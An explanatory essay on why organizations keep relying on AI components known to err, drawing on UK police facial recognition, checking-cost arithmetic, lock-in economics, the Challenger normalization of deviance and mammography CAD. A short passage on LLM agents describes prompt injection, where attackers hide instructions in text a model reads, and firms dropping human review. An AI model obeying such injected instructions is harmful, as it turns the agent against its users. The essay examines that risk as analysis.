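# How organizations come to depend on AI components they know are unreliable

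## What it means to depend on a component known to be unreliable

Many organizations keep using machine-learning systems for important work after learning that the systems make frequent or serious errors. In September 2024, for example, British police chiefs learned that their face-matching software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. They tightened the software's settings, then loosened them a month later because police forces complained that they were getting too few leads.

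*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports, from internal police documents, that the forces lobbied because a tighter setting had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

AI software is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns that a computer found in examples, called training data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A language model is trained to continue text, and it does this well enough to summarize a document or write code. Many organizations rent a language model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a supplier's computers and receive answers.

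A *component* is a model, or a product built on one, whose output feeds other software or people's decisions. It is *known to be unreliable* when the organization using it has measured, heard about or admitted errors that matter for the task. The organization *depends* on the component when stopping it would take more than going back to how the organization worked before.

An organization that learns of the errors can respond in several ways. The police chiefs chose a *restriction*, which limits what people may use a component for while it stays in service. Officers could see only the closer matches. A *rollback*, or return to an earlier version, would have done little for them, because versions from before a 2021 update had similar bias and found far fewer of the right people. *Withdrawal* means taking the component out of service, with or without a replacement. In 2025, police in New South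 Wales switched off an old tool from the same supplier, the German firm Cognitec. They declined to say why, and according to Information Age's *NSW Police switch off Cognitec facial recognition*, they were already buying a system that would bring similar technology back. A withdrawal can also be temporary. Essex police paused their use of live facial recognition cameras over possible racial bias, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. How much any of these responses disrupts work depends largely on the *fallback*, meaning the staff, skills and procedures that let work continue without the component.

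### Reliable for what, and known to whom

The British software scores each of about 19 million custody photographs for its likeness to a suspect's picture and returns those above a threshold. Raising the threshold returns fewer wrong people (false positives) but leaves out the right person more often (false negatives), so the same software can appear reliable or unreliable depending on the threshold its users choose.

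A component can also look good or bad depending on what its users want from it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of National Physical Laboratory tests of facial recognition software reports that when the right person's photograph was in the database, the software returned it in over 99% of searches. The laboratory also found that at certain settings the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. It may be a decent tool for a trained operator who wants a list of faces to look through, but it is dangerous when a detective treats the list as proof. National guidance calls the results intelligence, meaning leads that officers must corroborate before acting. Yet according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators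 did not know this, and that officers had relied too heavily on a match in a small number of cases.

An error rate is meaningful only in relation to a specific task. The UK Parliament's science briefing office, POST, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and it puts the false-positive rate at 0.0003%. That rate is the number of false alerts as a share of all the faces that passed the cameras. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is ten in 2,077, or about 0.5%, well over a thousand times higher.

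Users often cannot tell when they have moved from a task a component does well to one it does badly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on management consultants. Consultants with a language model were 25% faster than those without one on tasks that suited it. The experimenters also chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but was just outside the model's abilities. Consultants with the model were faster on that task too, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

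"Known" needs the same care, since knowledge of errors is rarely in one place. Developers see test scores. Front-line users see particular failures, managers see complaints and budgets, and a supplier knows what its newer versions have fixed. In the police case the dates are unusually clear:

- Home Office tests in 2022 had already shown more false positives for women than for men.
- The laboratory passed its first findings to the Home Office between March and October 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to a minister's written answer, the Home Office's *Biometrics* (2025).
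- The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, heard only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

Cognitec had released the version in question in 2020 and updated it several times since, Biometric Update noted in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Some buyers may never have known enough to ask. The biometrics commissioner, William Webster, has warned that police forces acquire such tools without fully understanding them, Police Professional reported in *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026). So staff at an organization's headquarters can know about an error while the people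 acting on the output do not.

### When an unreliable component is worth using

None of this makes it foolish to keep a component that errs. People err too, and slow work has its own costs. Per case, use pays when

saving > cost of checking + (error rate × share of errors missed × loss per missed error)

Suppose an AI component saves an organization $10 per case but is wrong 5% of the time. Checking its output costs $2 per case, and each undetected error costs $500. If checkers miss 20% of the errors, the average cost per case is $2 + (0.05 × 0.2 × $500) = $7, which is less than the $10 saved. If they miss 50%, the cost rises to $2 + (0.05 × 0.5 × $500) = $14.50, and the organization loses money. It breaks even if checkers miss 32%. With no checking, the average cost is $25 per case.

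The component is the same in all of these cases, so neither a published accuracy figure nor the discovery that it makes mistakes is enough to decide whether an organization should use it.

Strictly, the loss should include only the errors beyond those that the old way of working let through. Suppose staff working alone got 1% of cases wrong, at the same cost of 500 per error. Those errors cost an average of 5 per case, and avoiding them raises the component's total benefit to 15. Using the component then saves money even when checkers miss half its errors, though only 0.5 per case. This is probably the best defence of many unreliable components, but it requires that someone measured how often staff were wrong without them.

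When nobody can estimate the loss from a missed error, an organization can still work out how large that loss must be before a tool stops being worth using. Lijo calculates this threshold as a "break-even defect cost". A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. A manager may be sure that an error takes longer than that without knowing exactly how long.

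An organization can estimate how much time an unreliable tool saves without knowing whether the benefit outweighs the losses. The Home Office piloted a language-model tool that summarizes interviews with asylum seekers, and estimated that it could save caseworkers 23 minutes per case in reviewing transcripts. Specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. Of the caseworkers who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. These figures give an estimated saving and an approximate error rate, but the Home Office would also need to know the cost of the specialists' time, how many errors they missed, and the harm done when a summary omits the fact on which someone's claim depends. The tool was not yet in operational use when the minister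 answered.

The share of errors missed is usually the least certain number, partly because it depends on what checkers believe. In Lijo's model, a worker looks for an error that takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Another minute of looking is worthwhile if the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the 590 minutes saved by finding it, is more than one minute. The worker should therefore stop when the chance that an error remains has fallen to 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. This threshold is the same however many errors the AI made to begin with. A better AI lets the worker stop sooner, but just as many errors escape, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

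That result assumes the person checking knows the true error rate. Someone who underestimates it checks too little and produces what Lijo calls "faster and worse" work. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when the prompt gave the true error rate. When the prompt understated the rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. In the invented example, halving the component's error rate to 2.5% raises the cost per case from 7 to 8.25 if checkers relax and miss 50% of errors instead of 20%.

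The effort needed to check an AI tool's output also varies greatly with the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that this matters more than how often a tool errs. Copying fields out of a form is easy to verify, so a tool can be worth using even if someone reviews every output. In work that calls for judgement, the review may take nearly as long as deciding afresh. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds that a quick first look catches obvious errors, but deeper ones need an independent recalculation or an expert. That paper also rightly considers the worker and the institution separately, since a worker who spends time checking while someone else bears the loss has a strong incentive to skimp. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow because automation keeps getting cheaper while expert checking gets more expensive,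 and that organizations will respond by deploying systems unchecked.

Whether the police software is worth using also depends on whose losses are counted, because the force gains the leads while a wrongly suspected person bears much of the harm. The Home Office defends the software by saying that a trained operator and then an investigating officer review every match. This implies that they miss very few errors, but the Home Office's summary gives no figure. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. The APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners, said the lack of proven harm was "more by luck than design".

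### The difference between use and dependence

An organization can use a component every day and benefit from it, yet still be free to stop. Use does not imply trust either, since many programmers work with coding assistants they distrust. One can distinguish use from dependence by estimating what a month without the component would cost and whether that cost is rising.

Suppose the office in the invented example handles 1,000 cases a month, its checkers miss 20% of errors, and it gains 3 per case by using the component. At first the office uses the component without depending on it, because it can go back to the old way and lose only 3,000 a month. Two years later, the people who did the work by hand have left, and another department has built software around the component's output. A month without the component now costs the same 3,000 plus, say, 15,000 for temporary staff, overtime and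 delays. The office has come to depend on the component, even though the component itself may not have changed.

If the checkers get careless and miss half the errors, the component loses the office 4.5 per case, or 4,500 a month, so by the condition above the office should stop using it. But if it takes four months to hire and train people again, stopping costs 60,000, and the office needs more than thirteen months of avoided losses to recover that. A manager with a one-year budget will keep the component. That may even be the right decision if a sound replacement will arrive in a year and can be installed at no extra cost, because waiting for it costs 54,000, which is less than stopping now. The case for waiting is much weaker if the replacement is late, or if the losses fall on people outside the office.

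British police came close to running this test in 2024, when the higher threshold removed most of the software's results for a few weeks. Their documents describe "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit". Forces clearly lost something they valued. It is harder to say whether they depended on it, because their complaints are about lost leads and don't show how well detectives could still find suspects by other means.

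There is better evidence that the number of searches was rising. Wilding and Boffey report that police made more than half a million of these searches between 2018 and 2024, and POST counts 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024 alone. If the two counts cover the same system, about half of the searches took place in the last of those seven years. By December 2025 the Home Office put the rate at around 25,000 a month. It had bought a new algorithm, which testers found could run without significant bias, and planned operational trials for early 2026, but the old software stayed in service until a replacement was ready. More searches do not by themselves prove dependence, but when officers start an investigation from a match, they do not start it another way. Such habits can keep people using a product they would no longer choose afresh, which economists call lock-in.

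## Why inferior technologies stay in use: explanations from 1980 to 1996

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge described how people get stuck with technologies they regret. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to say what they should change. By the time the harms are plain, other things have come to rely on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

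Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see these harms, but by then changing the car meant changing many other things too, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help, and advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that staying able to change course also costs money, and that if nobody can predict a technology's harms, nobody can tell how much that flexibility is worth. He answered his own objection by arguing that people are seldom so ignorant.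 Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, was much easier than forecasting those of the petrol car in 1908.

Machine learning is usually closer to the electric car. An organization can measure a model's error rate before using it, but it is much harder to know early on who will come to rely on the output and how much harm a missed error will do. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies more to the consequences of an AI component's errors than to the errors themselves.

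### How early adopters can tip a market

Collingridge described entrenchment, and the economist W. Brian Arthur added a mathematical model of how it builds up. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur considered technologies that improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that the improvement can come from makers, who learn by producing more, or from users, who gain when others have compatible equipment.

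In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and choose technology A or technology B. Each person's payoff depends only on how many people chose that technology earlier, and each keeps the chosen technology for good. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody advertises it or cuts its price. Arthur gave these payoffs for one version of the model:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
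|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first person would get a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, and so chooses A. Each person who chooses A makes it slightly better for the next, while B still offers 4, so everyone after the first chooses A too. When 50 people have chosen A, the next one can get 15 from it, but only 4 as the first user of B.

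If 100 people adopt A, their payoffs total 1,495, assuming that payoffs rise steadily between the numbers in the table. If they all adopted B instead, the total would be 1,885. The group ends up with the worse technology even though each person chose the better option available at the time.

In another version, chance determines which technology wins. Half the people naturally prefer A by two points and half prefer B by two points, and every adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff. People follow their preferences at first, but once one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, its advantage outweighs the two-point preference and everyone chooses it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general rule that the lead must exceed the strength of the preference divided by the gain per adopter, here 2 ÷ 0.1. Because people arrive in random order, the lead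 rises and falls until one technology's lead exceeds this threshold. A technology that happens to get ten adopters ahead will go on to win about three times in four.

Arthur (1983) had worked out much of this several years earlier in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. He pointed out that a small subsidy does nothing for the losing technology once the gap is wide, while a large one may drive out the winner. He also thought that the most common real case was simpler than his models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. One of his examples was FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. The British police software, which stayed in service after its supplier had produced newer versions, fits this description quite well.

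### Switching costs

Arthur's latecomers are stuck because of what other people chose, but switching costs can also keep a customer stuck with its own earlier choice. These are what a user must spend or lose to change supplier or version, such as the cost of converting records, retraining staff and testing the replacement.

Suppose switching suppliers would cost a firm $12,000, and the firm expects to use whichever product it picks for another 24 months. Switching then saves money only if the current product costs the firm over $500 a month more than a rival's would, whether through a higher price or through errors.

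Suppliers take customers' switching costs into account when they set prices. Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, surveyed research on how suppliers choose between charging little now to win customers and charging more to profit from those who are already locked in. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, added that suppliers compete in advance for this later power over customers, for example with introductory offers. Lock-in is therefore not always a bad bargain for buyers, because a buyer who foresees high prices later can demand a large enough discount at the start.

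That defence works less well for errors the buyer discovers only after the purchase, because the buyer could not have bargained over them. It also assumes that the same party gets the discount and suffers the later losses. A firm that rents a language model can become dependent on one supplier's model once its instructions and tests suit that model. If the model then makes serious errors, the firm's customers may suffer most of the losses.

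### How often does the worse technology win?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought Arthur's table left out the people with the most reason to prevent the bad outcome. In their 1995 article *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they consider what would happen if somebody owned technology B and knew it would become better. The owner could pay people to adopt it early and charge more later.

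In Arthur's own example, this could be cheap. The first adopter of B needs a payment of 6 to match A's starting payoff of 10, the second needs 5.7, and after 20 adopters B needs no more help. The payments add up to 63, and with 100 adopters the total payoff rises by 390. An owner of A could also offer payments, but would have less to gain. The market would still settle on A only if somebody knew that B was better and yet failed to profit from it, which Liebowitz and Margolis considered unlikely.

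They also distinguished regret from avoidable error. People may choose well given what they know and later wish they had chosen differently. That is unfortunate, but it is inefficient in a useful sense only if a better outcome was achievable at the time, or is achievable now, after counting all the costs of getting there. They said that nobody had demonstrated a real case of such inefficiency.

Suppose that, in the table's example, 50 people have already adopted A and only 50 more will ever come. The newcomers will get about 873 in total if they choose A, and about 568 if they start again with B. B would have been the better choice at the outset, but switching now would be better only if more than 111 people were still to come. Similarly, an organization may rightly regret adopting an AI component and still be right to keep it.

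This criticism weakened the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David had argued in 1985 that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY too. The Dvorak keyboard, a better layout from the 1930s, never caught on. But as Puffert recounts, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that claims of Dvorak's dramatic superiority rested on dubious experiments. They cited studies that found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated it at nearer 10%, but even that does not justify retraining the world's typists.

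Liebowitz and Margolis made a similar case about video recorders. VHS and Sony's Betamax were technically close, although many people believed that Betamax had lost to an inferior format. VHS used a bigger cassette that held more tape. When Betamax could record for two hours, VHS could record for four, and buyers wanted enough time to record a football game.

David and other defenders of the theory replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had criticized the wrong claim. Puffert, one of them, says that the interesting cases usually involve people who could not foresee the payoffs. An outcome can depend on accidents of history and cost a great deal even if no one missed an obvious profit. For instance, most of the world's railways use a track width that came from a group of English coal mines. Many engineers would now prefer a wider one, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion.

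Britain's coal wagons are a harder case for the sceptics. The railways kept using small, antiquated wagons until after the Second World War. The historian Peter Scott estimated that replacing them and the equipment around them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, had defended the wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from small deliveries.

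The small wagons stayed in use because the party that had to pay for replacing them could not collect enough of the benefit. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons soon disappeared after the government nationalized both the mines and the railways. Even in this case, it is not quite certain that the loss was avoidable, because Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the law sooner.

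The evidence supports Liebowitz and Margolis on keyboards and video recorders, and also supports their claim that a bad outcome lasts only if something protects it. The coal wagons show one way this can happen. They are also a closer parallel to the police software than keyboards are, because the people harmed by a false match don't decide whether to keep the software.

Organizations often stay locked in to a bad component, even though a chief executive who knows it is bad can order everybody to stop using it. No one in a market has that authority, so lock-in ought to be much rarer inside organizations. It often persists there because of how people in organizations treat bad news.

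### How organizations get used to failure

The American organizational psychologist Barry Staw studied escalation of commitment, his term for putting more resources into a failing course of action. In a 1976 experiment, he asked business students to play an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Some students made the first decision themselves, while others took over from a predecessor who had made it. Staw then told them how the chosen part had performed and gave them more money to allocate. Students gave the most to that part when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

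Staw argued that people want to justify their earlier decisions. In a 1981 article he added that leaders also want to look consistent, because others admire leaders who stick to a plan. If these motives also keep unreliable AI components in use, a manager who pushed for one should be slower to remove it than a newcomer, and replacing the manager may help more than another accuracy report.

Keeping a failing component doesn't by itself prove escalation, though. A sensible manager ignores money already spent and looks only at future costs and returns. A project that has wasted $1 million is still worth finishing if the last $50,000 of work will bring in $80,000. The manager in the earlier example keeps a losing component because a one-year budget creates a bad incentive, not to defend a past decision. A budget covering more years would fix that.

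The American sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation is more disturbing because it doesn't depend on pride or bad incentives. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) studies why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After some early flights, engineers found that gas had damaged the seals, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage, concluded that the seals had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When they found more damage after later flights, they judged it against what they had already accepted. NASA repeatedly approved flights despite the known fault. On the January 1986 flight, Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch and all seven crew members died (Wright, 2025, *Normalization of Deviance*).

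Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although many readers had assumed that they broke them under pressure. In NASA's formal fault reviews, they judged each new piece of damage to be an acceptable risk. An organization can therefore document a fault and discuss it at every review while growing more comfortable with it.

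### Do these theories fit AI?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to language-model agents, programs that let a model take actions such as sending email or running code. He argues, as quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), that companies know a model does not always follow instructions and know about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Yet they let agents act on untrusted output, usually nothing goes wrong, and over time they relax or skip human review because "it worked last time".

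The central mistake is the same as NASA's. If an agent has run 1,000 times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company that then runs it 100,000 times a month could see about 300 failures a month. This calculation assumes that future runs will be like past ones, but an attacker has reason to make them different, so a thousand runs without an attack are almost no evidence of how the agent will behave under attack.

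The comparison is weaker in other ways. NASA's engineers could examine the damaged seals after each flight, so they received warnings and explained them away. A company may never notice that someone has misused its agent, and so may get no warning at all. Vaughan also found people following a formal review, while Rehberger describes people who drop the review. That may be plain corner-cutting, which stricter enforcement could stop, but enforcement would not have stopped what Vaughan described.

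British police chiefs don't fit the pattern neatly either, because they openly accepted a trade-off when they loosened their software's settings. If they took the lack of known wrongful arrests as reassurance, that would be much closer to what Vaughan meant.

Arthur's model has a recent descendant too. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts it to people who delegate work to AI and stop checking the results. In Hila's version a user's payoff is

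payoff = quality of results ÷ effort + (benefit per fellow user × number of users)

Quality can improve at first, but past some level of use it falls, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output. Suppose each user's payoff is quality divided by effort, plus 0.1 for each fellow user. Effort is 2, and quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 with each new user. With almost no users, the payoff is 5. With 100 users, quality has halved to 5 but the payoff has risen to 12.5, so people have more reason to join even though the work is worse.

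All of this depends on how much users benefit from others using the same technology. If that benefit is zero in the example, the payoff drops from 5 to 2.5 and people have a reason to leave. Hila offers theory and no measurements, so the paper doesn't show how large the benefit is. It was clearly large for railways, which had to run on one another's tracks. Colleagues who share an AI tool may gain something from common formats, but an employee who quietly starts checking the output again keeps nearly all of that gain. Arthur's adopters also choose once and permanently, whereas people who use software can switch later, and little stops them if there are no switching costs.

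Hila's other argument is more convincing. Suppose two workers can each check the AI's output or pass it on unchecked. Each gets 3 if both check and 2 if neither does. If only one checks, the careful worker gets 1 and the fast one gets 4. Each worker does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both get 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The argument assumes that the fast worker can escape blame, which is often true when errors surface months later in another department. Hila suggests that audits and penalties could change the payoffs, and here the chief executive does have an advantage over a market, if someone can trace an error to the person who let it through.

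### An illustrative calculation: withdrawing at month 1, 6 or 18

These theories describe different obstacles, but a manager has to weigh them together to decide when to stop using a technology. The amounts below are invented for illustration and do not estimate the cost of any real withdrawal, such as the removal of Anthropic's Claude from Pentagon systems in 2026.

An insurer installs a component that sorts claims and plans to replace it after 36 months. Its errors turn out to cost $20,000 a month more than the component saves. Meanwhile, other teams build their work around its output, staff forget how to sort claims by hand, and auditors certify procedures that include it. Withdrawing it costs $15,000 for each team that needs new software, $1,000 for each employee who needs retraining, and $25,000 for each procedure that auditors must certify again.

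| End of month | Teams | Staff to retrain | Procedures to recertify | Cost of withdrawal | Losses avoided by month 36 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $15,000 | $700,000 | $685,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 | $95,000 | $600,000 | $505,000 |
| 18 | 12 | 40 | 4 | $320,000 | $360,000 | $40,000 |

The component stays just as bad, but the case for withdrawing it nearly disappears. By month 20, withdrawal would avoid only $320,000 of losses, so it would only break even if its cost had stopped rising at month 18. From then on, the insurer does better to keep the component until the replacement arrives, even though it knows the component is bad.

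The insurer will rarely know at month 1 that the component is bad. Suppose there is an even chance that it is good and saves $10,000 a month. Withdrawing it at month 1 then gains the insurer $160,000 on average, compared with keeping it for all 36 months. That is half of the $700,000 in losses avoided if the component is bad, minus half of the $350,000 in savings lost if it is good, minus the $15,000 cost of withdrawal. If the insurer instead waits until month 6, learns whether the component is good, and withdraws it only if it is bad, the average gain is $252,500. If the insurer doesn't learn this until month 18, the average gain is $20,000.

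Waiting five months is therefore worthwhile, but the losses from waiting seventeen months far exceed the value of the evidence. This result depends on the insurer's initial estimate of the chance that the component is bad. If that estimate is above about 67%, the insurer should withdraw at month 1 rather than wait even until month 6. Waiting until month 18 is better than withdrawing at month 1 only if the estimate is below about 36%. Real evidence is imperfect, which makes waiting even less attractive.

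The insurer could also wait, while keeping other teams, staff routines and certified procedures from depending on the component. Withdrawal at month 6 would then still cost $15,000 instead of $95,000. If there is an even chance that the insurer will need to withdraw, this restriction is worth up to $40,000, or up to $152,500 if the insurer won't know until month 18. This calculation is one way to answer Croy's question about how much flexibility to buy, although the insurer must subtract whatever the other teams would have gained from using a good component.

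Finally, suppose the insurer bears only $5,000 of the $20,000 monthly loss from a bad component, and its customers bear the rest. At month 6 it would still withdraw the component, because withdrawal would cost it $95,000 and save it $150,000. At month 18 withdrawal would cost it $320,000 and save it only $90,000, so it would keep the component, even though withdrawal would leave the insurer and its customers together $40,000 better off.

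## Mammography software that spread because it was paid for, 1998 to 2018

Health insurers paid American breast-screening clinics a fee each time they used computer-aided detection (CAD), which gave the clinics a simple reason to keep a doubtful component. CAD software examines a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and marks areas that might be cancer. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets the image, would usually read it unaided, then look at the marks and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

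Mammography software was a sensible idea because it offered a cheap substitute for a second radiologist. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker report in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (2019) that a single radiologist can miss 16% to 31% of detectable cancers. A second radiologist catches some of these, but 72% of the American radiologists in one survey they describe did not use second readings for screening.

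The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998. The early evidence came mostly from laboratory studies, in which researchers ran such software on selected mammograms and counted the cancers it marked. In ordinary screening, however, only about five women in every 1,000 have cancer, and the software put up to four marks on a typical mammogram. Its strongest supporters thought it could raise detection by about 20%. Even with that increase, a radiologist screening 1,000 women would find one extra cancer among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

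Radiologists therefore knew from daily experience that nearly all the marks were wrong. The software could still be useful, because dismissing a false mark takes only seconds. But radiologists could not tell from their own experience whether the marks helped overall. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year sees about ten women with cancer. If the software raised or lowered the share of cancers caught by five percentage points, that would be a difference of one cancer every two years.

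### How payment spread the software

In 2001, radiologists used the software for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. That year Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, to pay for it, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. Among Medicare patients in one large sample, use rose from 3.6% of mammograms in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006, according to *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (2012). *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) reports that, across Medicare nationally, screening mammograms increased by 2% between 2004 and 2008, while those read with the software increased by 91%, to 74% of the total.

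Medicare paid about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid over $20. Masud and colleagues describe a small study in which reviewing the software's marks added 23 seconds to each reading. At that rate, Medicare's $7 comes to about $1,100 for each extra hour of a radiologist's time. Clinics had to buy and maintain the software out of this money, so busy clinics had the most to gain.

At $7 for each Medicare patient and $20 for everyone else, the software would bring in about $157,000 a year for a clinic that screened 10,000 women annually, a third of them on Medicare. The clinic's radiologists would still read every image themselves, so they would be in less danger of losing the skill than clinicians who let software do the work. The clinic could therefore switch the software off overnight, but it would lose income it depended on, even if it did not need the software to find cancer.

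The timing is consistent with payment causing the software's spread, but clinics were also replacing film with digital machines, which made the software easier to run. Even so, digital equipment cannot explain most of the early growth. *External Validation of Medicare Claims Codes for Digital Mammography and Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton, Zhu and colleagues, 2012) examined Medicare mammograms from four states. In 2006, 23.1% were digital, but radiologists had used the software on 56.7% of those with records of whether it was used. Well over half of the software's use must therefore have been on film. Private offices also used it more than hospitals did in 2008, for 81% of Medicare screening mammograms against 70%. Payment could account for this difference, but the gap is small enough to have other explanations.

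### What happened in ordinary clinics

In 2007 Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published the first large study of the software in everyday use. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. After seven of the facilities adopted the software, their radiologists called back 13.2% of women instead of 10.1%, and biopsies rose by 20%. The rate of cancers found hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Fenton's team estimated that the software led radiologists to recall about 157 women, and biopsy 15 of them, for each additional cancer found.

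Supporters could fairly object that this was an early product that radiologists were still learning to use. The share of cancers caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0% after the seven facilities adopted it. They had seen only 156 women with cancer in that time, so chance could easily explain the rise, but a useful gain couldn't be ruled out either. Fenton's team then repeated the study with over 1.6 million film mammograms from seven states. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011) again reported more false alarms and no improvement in detecting invasive cancer, the kind that has spread into surrounding tissue.

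In 2015, a team led by the radiologist Constance Lehman published the study that did most to settle the matter. The team compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists worked at 66 facilities, and the team used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the radiologist caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly cleared.

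| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the same 107 radiologists | 90.7% | 89.6% |

The results for the 107 radiologists are the most alarming because they compare the same people with and without the software, but they are weaker evidence than the comparison of all 271. These radiologists typically used the software for 93% of their readings, so the rest may have been unusual cases, and Lehman's team advised caution about the result. It does have a plausible explanation, since an earlier experiment had found that radiologists were more likely to pass over a visible abnormality when the software had not marked it.

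That larger comparison was not a randomized trial, and radiologists may have used the software more for difficult images. Still, its results make a large benefit unlikely. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was an increase in sensitivity of about one percentage point.

The false alarms that Fenton had found in 2007 were also gone. Radiologists using the software now recalled slightly fewer women than those without it. They may have learned to ignore the marks, which would have removed most of the harm and the possible benefit. In the small timing study, the marks changed the radiologist's conclusion in only five of 267 cases.

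Lehman's team put the cost of the software at over $400 million a year, and figures from the time give roughly the same total. Americans had about 38.8 million mammograms a year. About 80% were for screening, and radiologists read perhaps 83% of those with the software, which makes nearly 26 million payments. If a third were at Medicare's $7 and the rest at $20, the total is about $404 million.

Lehman called the software "a story of getting ahead of ourselves" (quoted in Yee, 2015, *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*). In a commentary on the study, Fenton urged Congress to stop Medicare from paying for the software.

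### Why clinics kept using it

By then clinics had had eight years to respond to Fenton's first results. John Keen, a radiologist in Chicago, expected that some had given up the software, so his team surveyed digital mammography facilities. The share using it was 91.4% in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016, according to the trade publication Radiology Business. Digital facilities also grew from 29% of certified facilities in 2007 to 82% in 2012, so the steady share meant that many more clinics were using the software.

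Payment is enough to explain this, but no one can show that it was the only cause, because the fee stayed in place throughout and there was no group of unpaid clinics to compare.

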